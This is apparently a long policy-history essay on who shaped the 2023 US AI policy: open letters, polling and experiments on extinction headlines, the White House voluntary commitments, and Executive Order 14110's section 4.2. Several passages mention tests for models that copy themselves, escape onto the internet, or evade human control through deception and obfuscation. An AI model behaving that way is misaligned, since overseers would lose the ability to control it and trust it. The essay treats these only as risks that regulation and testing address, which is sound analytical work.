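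That reading is weak because the executives might have said much of this without the nonprofit. It did not have to persuade them that AI carried risks. The pause letter quotes an OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Altman and his rivals also had their own access to heads of government and could have raised extinction there, as they perhaps did. The nonprofit most plausibly contributed the timing, the plain word "extinction", and the public agreement among competitors.

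The executives' signatures also gave politicians who already distrusted the companies a reason to discount the statement. *Measuring the Machine* records that the AI researcher Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference". Meredith Whittaker, among others, noted that some of the people warning of catastrophe had the power to stop building the technology.

The letters left traces in what politicians said, mostly in Britain. A Washington Post report, reprinted by ITPro Today as *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), placed Rishi Sunak's announcement of the summit in the days after the extinction statement, with policymakers "in a state of panic". In the same report Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said Sunak's alarm began with the March letter. Tudorache was arguing that Europe had been paying attention to AI while Britain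 had not, so he had a reason to portray Sunak as reacting to headlines. According to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk from AI had also been discussed at the White House and raised from the President's lectern in the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit.

### What headlines about extinction do to people

Unlike polls, experiments let researchers decide who sees which message. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with the opening lines of each story. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about present harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. A control group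 read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed.

Participants who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were higher by 0.28 points in the first study, about 7 percent of the scale's range, and by 0.25 in the third. Both increases remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and was not significant after correction.

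Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In their second study, participants who saw existential headlines rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction, and the third study didn't replicate it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the effect of such talk on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is still an open question.

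The experiments show that headlines like those the letters generated can slightly raise concern about catastrophe, but they don't measure how large the effect was in the spring of 2023. Reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than months of news, which suggests the real effect was larger. The participants had also already lived through 2023, and the first headline about extinction that someone reads may have more effect than the fiftieth. The published analysis covers only beliefs about AI, so it doesn't show whether more worried participants wanted more regulation.

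In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. This ranking is the more useful result for judging influence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reached a similar view. It argued that extinction warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when the subject is work, relationships or mental health.

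Policy based on public worry would therefore have dealt mostly with jobs, misinformation and bias, as much of Executive Order 14110 does. Public alarm is a decent explanation for why governments acted on AI in 2023, but a poor one for the Bletchley Declaration's language about catastrophic harm and control, or for the order's clause on models that evade human oversight. Someone closer to the drafting had to supply that language, though it could as easily have been a lab or an official as a nonprofit.

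### From concern to policy

Polls don't establish even the simpler claim that worried voters made governments act, partly because they don't show whether politicians were responding to voters. The Pew survey that recorded the jump in concern began on 31 July 2023, ten days after the White House announced the voluntary commitments, so it can't have prompted them. Officials might have sensed the public mood from the news, YouGov's April poll or their own families, but showing that would require evidence from the officials.

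The polls don't show whether voters cared enough about AI to reward or punish politicians over it. Pew and YouGov raised the subject themselves and asked people how they felt about it, without making them weigh AI against inflation, health care or immigration, as a politician facing an election has to. Half the country could therefore be "more concerned than excited" about AI even if the issue decided almost nobody's vote.

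The later polls give some reason to doubt that concern drove policy. Pew's figure was 51 percent in August 2024 and 52 percent in June 2026, in a sample of 3,488 adults. It held steady because concern rose among adults under 30, from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, and fell among those aged 50 to 64, from 59 to 47 percent. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. In YouGov's closest recent question, from *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but the question did not name AI.

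By most of these measures, the American public is about as worried in 2026 as it was in the summer of 2023. In between, a new president revoked the executive order, when about half of Americans still told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. The order was therefore signed and revoked at about the same level of public worry. Worry may still have mattered in 2023, when it was new and rising and the administration was inclined to act.

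## White House officials' accounts of the voluntary commitments and the decision to regulate

Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, ran the White House's work on AI in 2023 and has explained it in at least four interviews, two with the Associated Press and Politico Magazine around the time of the executive order and two on podcasts after he left office. In them he talks repeatedly about faked voices, fraud and the government's failure to deal with social media, and hardly mentions human extinction.

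### What alarmed Reed and Biden

Reed is a domestic policy specialist who had worked for President Clinton and doesn't claim to be a technologist. From 2015 to 2020 he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and technology for parents. He was also a lead negotiator on California's 2018 privacy law, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). Politico Magazine's November 2023 profile of Reed revisited these earlier fights over social media and privacy. By its account, Reed already thought that Washington had failed to control one technology.

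He was less prepared for ChatGPT. In Sidecar's *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, he recalled that some colleagues had worried about AI beforehand, mainly from a national security standpoint, "but most of us didn't see it coming". This is probably the most trustworthy part of his accounts, because an official who wanted to claim foresight wouldn't say it. It also fits what the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) told clients in May 2023, that federal policymakers had expressed increasing alarm about AI following ChatGPT's success.

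In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could turn three seconds of someone's voice into a whole fake conversation. The president therefore made labels and watermarks a priority, and he wanted to protect older people from scam calls in a relative's cloned voice. He also believed the government had acted too late on social media. The report's only story about an AI escaping human control concerns a *Mission: Impossible* sequel that Biden watched with Reed at Camp David. Reed said the president "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film's villain, a rogue AI.

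Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, also emphasised harms that were already happening. In May 2024 she told the Associated Press that everyone had been speculating about where generative AI's first real harms would come, and that the answer was sexual deepfakes of real people, including children (Fortune, 2024).

The aides had reasons to tell these stories. Biden was 80 and running for re-election, and they described him as so curious about AI that a 30-minute meeting on the order ran to 70 minutes in the week of a mass shooting. Voice cloning is also easier to explain to a reporter than a model that deceives its overseers, so a White House moved by warnings of extinction might still have talked about grandparents and scam calls. But Reed gave much the same answer years later, when he had less need for favorable coverage. He told Sidecar that engineered pandemics and cyberattacks were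 "theoretical downsides", and that in the near term he worried more about people repeating the mistakes of social media. By then he was working for Common Sense Media again, which may have affected his answer.

### The Center for Humane Technology's access

The Center for Humane Technology is the clearest case of a nonprofit with access to Reed. According to a Politico Magazine profile, he had helped to found it. Reed met its leaders in the spring of 2023, shortly after they gave "The AI Dilemma", a talk that compared the race to release AI with the race that had shaped social media. The meeting "hardened" a belief he already had, according to the profile.

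That is weak evidence that the meeting caused anything. If Reed was already very likely to push for action, making him more certain could raise the chance of action only slightly. The meeting might have brought the policies forward by making him move faster, but nothing in his interviews indicates that it did. His connection to the center also predated the campaigns of 2023. He had spent five years at Common Sense Media and would probably have heard the center's case without an open letter or a grant.

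The center may have been passing on concerns from inside the AI companies. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a page about the talk, says that people in the AI industry came to the center that spring with their worries. If so, the concerns went from lab employees to the center and then to the White House. The center would deserve credit for conveying them, and perhaps for making them persuasive, but the employees would have been worried without it.

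Tristan Harris, the center's co-founder, met Biden on 20 June at a hotel in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2023), the other guests included Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against bias in AI. Harris described the meeting that week in KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). He had focused on "truth, trust and democracy", using examples such as a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft. The group didn't discuss specific regulatory proposals.

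Tristan Harris was worried about worse things than deepfakes. In March he had told an audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. When the interviewer asked whether he was one of them, he said he didn't want to alarm people. He also compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for international agreements. Yet when he made his case to Biden, he chose to talk about deepfakes, which already scared the president.

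Harris said he was discussing specific proposals with other officials, including some in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House's science staff. He named one, legal liability for companies whose models cause harm. The voluntary commitments don't include it, and a president can't create a new liability regime by executive order. Harris may have had more success with proposals he didn't mention, though he had no obvious reason to leave them out.

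The center doesn't claim much credit either. Its page on the talk lists effects that include 3.6 million views and briefings to governors, and ends with a request for donations. It mentions "policy discussions at the highest levels" but not the White House or the executive order. Dür warns that groups may exaggerate their role to please supporters, so a bolder claim would be expected here. The omission may just be tact, but it is weak evidence that the talk's role was not decisive.

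Other nonprofits had at least as much access. In July, Vice President Harris met the heads of consumer, labour and civil rights groups, including AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Fair Housing Alliance. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil Rights Leaders*, all of them wanted AI policy to centre on the rights of workers, consumers and communities. Boak and O'Brien reported "significant pressure" on the White House from labour and civil rights groups. These groups were political allies of a Democratic president, which gave them influence that the organisers of the two open letters lacked.

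### The making of the voluntary commitments

The commitments began with a meeting on 4 May 2023. Vice President Harris and nine senior officials, including the national security adviser, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in, and no nonprofit attended. The White House (2023) readout lists three subjects of discussion, which were openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and protection against malicious actors and attacks. All three reappeared in the July commitments, as published reports on what models can do, testing before release, and security for model weights. The basic plan was therefore already under discussion at the May meeting.

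Officials asked the companies to suggest what they could promise, according to Politico Magazine, and the two sides then drafted the text together. By 20 June, Fortune reported, top officials were meeting about AI two or three times a week, and the administration was openly seeking commitments from companies. Reed chaired regular meetings on AI.

Reed told Sidecar that the companies were "eager" to make the commitments because their business depended on safe and trustworthy products. They also needed someone to convene them, because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on common practices among themselves. The White House became, in his words, "the table they could gather around". The Center for AI Safety had done something similar that May, when it got the heads of rival labs to sign a one-sentence statement about extinction.

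The White House announced the voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. The day before, officials told reporters they had consulted foreign governments, including Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

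Most of the voluntary commitments were close to what at least some of the companies were already doing. The table lists each commitment with an example of earlier practice and the nearest request in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter.

| Commitment | Practice before July 2023 | Nearest request in the pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Test models inside and outside the company before release | OpenAI used outside testers on GPT-4 | Safety protocols that independent experts audit |
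| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | No regular channel between rivals | Shared safety protocols |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Companies guarded weights as trade secrets | Tracking of leaked models |
| Let outsiders find and report weaknesses | OpenAI paid for reports of security bugs from April 2023 | None |
| Help users recognise AI-made audio and images | OpenAI put a small mark on its generated images | Watermarking |
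| Publish models' abilities and limits | OpenAI published a long safety document with GPT-4 | More transparent systems |
| Do research on risks to society, such as bias | The large labs had research teams on these risks | Public money for safety research |
| Use AI on problems such as disease and climate change | DeepMind had built AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The commitments match the pause letter fairly well but leave out its most demanding requests. The companies didn't promise to pause, submit to a regulator, let anyone track their computing power or accept liability. Each could refuse to sign, so the commitments could include only what all seven would accept. Protecting model weights, for instance, was a small concession in principle. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) described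 the promise as treating weights as "core intellectual property", which any company would want to do anyway.

The commitments also covered only generative models more powerful than the best then available, as a law firm's note on JD Supra pointed out, so GPT-4 was exempt. It was unclear who the outside testers would be or how they would be chosen, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). The only concrete example of such testing was a hacking convention in Las Vegas, where some companies had agreed to let people attack their models.

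Outside testing is still the commitment most likely to reflect nonprofit influence. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. When officials asked the labs for ideas in May, the labs had just tried outside testing, so a nonprofit could have affected the commitments through them without persuading anyone in government.

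But officials had a source of their own in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. It recommended testing systems before deployment and having independent evaluators examine them. Alondra Nelson, who led the office for most of the time it was writing the document, left the White House in February 2023, before either open letter. At the May meeting, according to the readout, officials asked the chief executives to act consistently with the Blueprint. The labs, the nonprofits and the White House had all favoured some form of outside testing by the spring of 2023, so the commitment would probably have survived in some form without any one of them. The nonprofits may have had more effect on what outsiders tested for, since the Blueprint was written with hiring and lending systems in mind, while the Alignment Research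 Center was testing whether an AI could evade its owners.

### What Sam Altman asked for

Recollections of who wanted what can change over time. Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 is better evidence of the labs' position, because he gave it in public, twelve days after the White House meeting and two months before the commitments.

Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He wanted safety standards that included tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit whether models met the standards. At the same hearing, he told senators his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world.

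Parts of this could have come from a safety nonprofit. The Alignment Research Center had tested for the same danger of a model copying itself. Altman's proposal for independent audits was nearly identical to the one in the pause letter, which he hadn't signed. If the same request appears later in an official text, comparing the wording won't show whether officials took it from the labs or the nonprofits, or whether the labs had first taken it from the nonprofits.

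Whether Altman sincerely wanted a licensing agency hardly matters for the question of who influenced policy, because he asked for one either way. Some people doubted him, since an agency would burden small competitors more than OpenAI. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, made a similar complaint about the July commitments, saying in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public that established firms could "kind of game it to benefit them".

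The White House gave the labs a voluntary version of the testing and auditing that Altman wanted, but no licensing agency. The lack of an agency doesn't show that officials rejected the idea, because only Congress could have created one, and Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR for the same report that "we do need legislation". The labs got more of what they wanted than the Future of Life Institute did, partly because they had asked for fewer measures that would hurt them.

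### The decision to issue an order

The White House decided on an executive order some time before 20 July, when officials told reporters that one was in development. A month earlier, Zients's office had been preparing a set of actions that the federal government could take. In August, the Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to Democrats, published *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (2023), which urged Biden to issue an order immediately. It may have influenced the order's contents, but it came too late to have prompted the decision. The open letters of March and May and the release of ChatGPT came early enough to have done so.

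Officials mostly attributed the decision to the president. Zients told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had said, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2024) that Biden's directive was to pull every lever the government had. She presented the order as a continuation of earlier work and said its eight principles "flow directly" from the AI Bill of Rights and other basic documents.

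Kelly's account is convincing for the order's sections on housing, lending and civil rights, which the Blueprint also covers. It is much less convincing for the requirement that developers report on their most powerful models, which has no counterpart in the Blueprint. Kelly also had good reason to present the 88-page order as one plan, since she was defending it on behalf of an administration still in office.

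*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who said the former president had helped with the order. RAND's president had said that his institute had helped too. Reed attributed the order's length to cabinet members, who were so excited by AI that they wanted their departments to do what they could. If he is right, many of the order's provisions came from the agencies that would have to carry them out.

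Reed has since described the order's central provisions in a way that would give the labs most of the credit. He told Sidecar that the most important things in it were the voluntary commitments, and told Hendrix in 2026 that the Biden administration's guardrails on frontier models were all ones that "the companies voluntarily agreed to". This understates what the order added. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents power over industry, to require developers to share their safety test results. Even if companies were already willing to do this, the legal requirement was new.

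Reed had reasons to play down how much the order compelled companies to do. He was defending it against the charge that it was heavy-handed, and the institute he now leads takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Even so, the connection he describes is plausible, because the companies had accepted testing in July and the government asked to see the results in October.

No official in these interviews names a safety nonprofit as the reason for the order. Officials tend to deny outside influence, and these officials had a particular reason to, because Politico's story about Open Philanthropy's network had appeared two weeks before the signing. Crediting a group linked to effective altruism would have given critics a quote to use. But Reed did talk about his meeting with the Center for Humane Technology. The officials' silence therefore only slightly lowers the chance that a safety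 nonprofit was decisive.

The officials' accounts don't explain why the order has a clause about models that evade human control. Fear of scam calls explains the watermarks, and the Blueprint explains the civil rights provisions. Reed credits "a couple of great people who were really driving the bus" on the order but doesn't name them in that interview. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic on secondment to the White House, became its top adviser on AI. By 2025 he was warning the journalist Ezra Klein that systems able to beat humans at almost any cognitive task might be close, according to Metacast's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein introduced him as someone with no connection to an AI lab. A warning from 2025 is poor evidence of what Buchanan believed two years earlier, or of who had persuaded him, but staff with his interests are a likelier source for the clause than a president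 worried about fake images.

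## Advocates' proposals compared with the text of Executive Order 14110

White House officials have explained the order's watermarking and civil rights provisions fairly well, but have said much less about section 4.2, which put new duties on companies building the most powerful models. Nonprofits, think tanks and labs all published proposals for such duties in 2023. Comparing the texts shows which proposals resemble the order, and their dates help rule some out as sources.

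### What section 4.2 required

A president can't impose obligations on private companies by executive order unless a law gives him the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for section 4.2. The text in the Federal Register gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies, to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, argued that this exceeded the president's authority because earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises.

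Companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or that showed an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about three things:

1. any training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the problems

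NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on whether a model could help non-state actors get biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself or spread. The interim rule didn't require companies to run these tests, and section 4.2 didn't bar them from releasing a model that did badly on them.

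The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be capable of before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. These thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own:

| What the duty covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
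| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A cluster that just met the threshold would need a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters run slower, so the rule applied to clusters that could train a covered model within a few weeks. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶, presumably because a small model trained on genetic data could be dangerous without being good at anything else.

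Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. These rules relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. They had a clear precedent inside government, since they extended an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021.

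### RAND's part in the drafting

In mid-December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of his article, RAND staff, including senior information scientist Jeff Alstott, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on section 4 in particular. RAND acknowledged providing only initial recommendations.

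Bordelon didn't think it was especially unusual for a think tank to be this close to the White House. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him a few days later in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, and he said the bigger issue was the ties between RAND's leaders, effective altruism and Open Philanthropy's money. Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting where some RAND employees raised concerns about the institute's AI work. RAND said the funding didn't influence the substance of its recommendations.

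The best-known evidence from RAND itself is a remark by its president, Jason Matheny, at an internal meeting in October 2023. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he said that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and "a key executive action" that the White House was expected to take the following week. Senator Ted Cruz, the Senate committee's senior Republican, appears to refer to this remark in the committee's letter, where he accuses Matheny of having "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft the order. That is an exaggeration. Matheny was speaking to his own staff, and in the quoted words he claimed only that RAND had informed the order, which a think tank can do by publishing a report that an official happens to read.

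In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News, for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, although RAND's researchers had provided expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers". This is compatible with what Matheny told his staff in October 2023, since the head of an institute can take pride in work he didn't do. But both speakers had reasons to slant their accounts. Matheny was telling his staff that their work mattered. By 2025 President Trump had revoked the order, and RAND, which runs four research centres for the federal government, had good reason to distance its president from it.

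RAND and its critics agree that RAND researchers gave the White House material for the order before Biden signed it. They disagree about how much, and about whether RAND wrote clauses or supplied details for ideas officials already had. If officials asked for the advice, as RAND says, they had probably already decided to act in this area and would have asked someone else if RAND hadn't existed. RAND was an obvious choice because Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked on technology at the National Security Council (NSC) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

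### Senator Cruz's six matches

Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations made to Congress by Alstott, a RAND official who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned that AI could help a lone actor cause a pandemic and proposed oversight at every stage from computer chips to release. The table compares his proposals with the order.

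| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check the identity of customers doing very large computations | Required reports on clusters, set no security standard for them, and proposed identity checks only for foreign cloud customers | Partial |
| Require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to keep them secure during and after training | Used the same threshold, but required developers only to report their security measures | Partial |
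| Have independent assessors review frontier models before, during and after training, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own test results | Weak |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Created no safe harbour; the nearest thing was a programme for reporting medical errors involving AI | None |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that produce it, check who their customers are | Encouraged DNA suppliers to screen customers, and planned to make federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that did | Partial |
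| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease | Called for standard screening methods, on the same terms, with no set length | Partial |

The order covered the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none in full. Cruz's claim is therefore true only if a shared subject counts as a match, and by that standard many other groups could also claim credit for most of section 4.

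The order differs most from Alstott's third recommendation, an independent assessment that he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model's development or release until its makers had fixed any problems. Under the order, a company could release a model immediately after reporting an alarming test result.

This doesn't prove that the White House rejected RAND's proposals. Alstott was speaking to senators, who could write a law requiring independent reviews, whereas Biden had to work within existing laws. Someone who wanted everything on Alstott's list but could only issue an executive order might have produced something like section 4.

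The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the most specific match, but it is not strong evidence of influence because the drafters might have arrived at it independently. Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system made before. Anyone who wanted to exempt existing models and preferred a round number would probably have chosen the same power of ten. Regulating by computing power is more distinctive than the number, but by the autumn of 2023 the idea was common among people who worked on AI governance.

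The cluster thresholds don't match. Nvidia's H100, the most sought-after AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format then common in training, so a cluster would have needed around 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold. In the chip's faster 8-bit format, it would have needed about 50,000, still five times Alstott's 10,000. If the clause began as a RAND draft, someone raised the threshold before Biden signed it.

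The matches on synthetic DNA are also weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because the government had already addressed the subject. The Department of Health and Human Services published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and the order told officials to build on existing government guidance. RAND may still have persuaded the White House to include the subject in an AI order.

### Who proposed it first

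Alstott testified 41 days before Biden signed the order and about two months after officials told reporters that they were preparing one. By then RAND may already have been advising the White House. His testimony could resemble the order because it was a public version of private advice, which would make RAND the source. It could also resemble the order because Alstott, a former White House official, had heard from old colleagues roughly what they were drafting and urged Congress to go further in the same direction.

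Cruz's comparison is an example of preference attainment, which works best when the request came before work on the policy began. RAND made such a request on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, two weeks before the date on the pause letter, and eight weeks before the White House met the heads of the labs.

Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, recommended eight actions to a Senate committee. His fourth recommendation matches the order most closely. It was to treat the powerful computers used for AI as critical infrastructure and to consider tracking where they go and what people use them for. Section 4.2 of the order did part of this by requiring reports on clusters, but it covered only the very largest ones and didn't track individual chips.

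Matheny also wanted the government to require watermarking in the AI systems it bought. The order directed the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider changes based on new guidance for labelling AI-made content. This provision is a fairly precise match for his request, which predates the pause letter's call for watermarks. But Reed's account of a president alarmed by fake images of himself suggests another explanation. With support from a think tank, an open letter and the president, the idea was likely to be included whichever of them influenced the drafters.

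The other six recommendations are broader:

- follow AI's effects on cyber defence and attack
- promote safe international standards
- consider a regulatory framework
- collect more intelligence on foreign AI
- bring experts into government on short appointments
- spend more on biosecurity

The order addresses most of these subjects, as almost any large American order on AI would. Matheny didn't mention a threshold for training, reports on test results, or models that copy themselves or escape human control.

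RAND's March testimony therefore came early enough to have influenced the order but is too general to explain its wording. The September testimony, which is specific enough, came too late. Alstott said he was building on Matheny's earlier statements to Congress, including *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, so RAND had been developing its ideas over the intervening months, while the White House was developing its own.

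### The July commitments and the labs' proposals

The interim list of tests in section 4.2 matches the companies' July commitments more closely than it matches anything in RAND's testimony. The companies had promised to test their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, for cyber capabilities, for the effects of using tools and controlling physical systems, and for the ability to copy themselves. The order lists nearly the same four dangers in the same sequence. The companies had also promised to test for societal risks such as bias, which the interim list leaves out.

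The commitments the White House negotiated in July, three months before the order, are the simplest explanation for the list, but they account for only part of it. They covered test results but contained no thresholds for computing power, no reports on clusters and no rules for foreign cloud customers. Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, written the week after the summit, described the order as having codified what many leading companies had already agreed to do, which is right only about test results.

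A safety nonprofit may still deserve some credit for the list, since the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for self-copying before Altman recommended such tests to senators. The idea could easily have passed from the nonprofit to the lab, then into the July commitments and the order, even if no official had heard of the Alignment Research Center. If so, self-copying would not have been on the list without the nonprofit's work, unless the labs would have thought of it themselves.

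The labs had also asked for something like the duty to report training. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, invited comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. In June, Anthropic replied by proposing that companies register large training runs with the government in advance, and OpenAI supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models. More than four months after Anthropic's proposal, the order required companies to report "ongoing or planned" training, which is close to what Anthropic had proposed. Alstott's recommendations came three months after Anthropic's and don't include a duty to report training runs as such. On the published evidence, the labs have a better claim than RAND to credit for this part of section 4.2.

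### "Frontier AI Regulation"

The third example in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is the clause that most needs explaining: "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Neither Matheny nor Alstott mentioned this danger in the testimony discussed here, but *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023, described it in almost the same words.

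Markus Anderljung of GovAI was the lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation", and his more than twenty co-authors included academics, people at other nonprofits, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcement of the standards, possibly through licences. It gave 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold, more than two months before Alstott suggested that figure.

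They also gave four examples of capabilities that could seriously endanger the public: enabling a non-expert to design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, powerful offensive cyber capability, evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation, and mass-producing persuasive disinformation. The order's definition includes all but the last. Its first example likewise refers to helping "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons.

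Two groups of writers are unlikely to pair "deception" with "obfuscation" by chance in definitions that share two other examples, even if both independently worry about AI systems that deceive their overseers. The resemblance is strong evidence that whoever wrote the order's definition had the paper, or a closely related text, in front of them. It comes close to the dated proposal that would count as conclusive evidence. It falls short because nobody has shown who passed the wording to the White House, and because writers and officials who know one another can circulate the same phrase before either group publishes it.

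The credit is also hard to assign, because several authors worked for labs and the White House could have received the paper from either side. The nonprofits still have a better claim to credit here than on the list of tests. GovAI's researcher led the work, and safety researchers had worried about the danger the clause describes well before the labs started lobbying about it. Without the nonprofits, the definition would probably have covered only weapons and cyberattacks.

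The clause on loss of control had less practical effect than its prominence suggests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own conditions, computing power determined which models companies had to report, so deleting the clause would not have changed any company's duties. The clause affected how the government framed the problem more than it affected the rules, because it put loss of control beside nuclear and biological weapons as an example of a serious security risk in an American presidential document.

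### Work inside the National Security Council

Officials could have supplied much of the rest of section 4.2 themselves. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, while working in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Buchanan became one of the main designers of the administration's October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

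Those restrictions treated large amounts of computing power as a national security matter nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials who had spent a year thinking about which countries were getting the most powerful chips would not have needed a think tank to suggest asking who had them in the United States. The cluster reports and the rules for foreign cloud customers fit this earlier work better than they fit the campaigns of 2023.

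Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Still, the president of RAND had earlier recruited him, and he would have been one of the officials weighing RAND's advice, which complicates the comparison between RAND and the NSC. If that counts as nonprofit influence, it came through an appointment and won't show up in a comparison of texts.

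Early drafts of section 4.2 with dates and names on them would settle most of these questions. White House drafts are presidential records, which the public can request starting five years after a president leaves office. For Biden's records, that is January 2030, though he can restrict access to confidential advice for longer.

### The rest of the order

The argument over RAND concerns a small part of the order, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. The table gives the approximate length of each part and some of the earlier work it drew on.

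| Part of the order | Pages | Earlier work it drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, principles and definitions | 5 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights; NIST's risk framework |
| Safety and security (section 4) | 8–9 | July commitments; 2021 order on cloud services; NIST's risk framework |
| Innovation, immigration and competition | 5–6 | Task force on a national AI research resource; CHIPS Act of 2022 |
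| Workers | 1 | Existing labour law |
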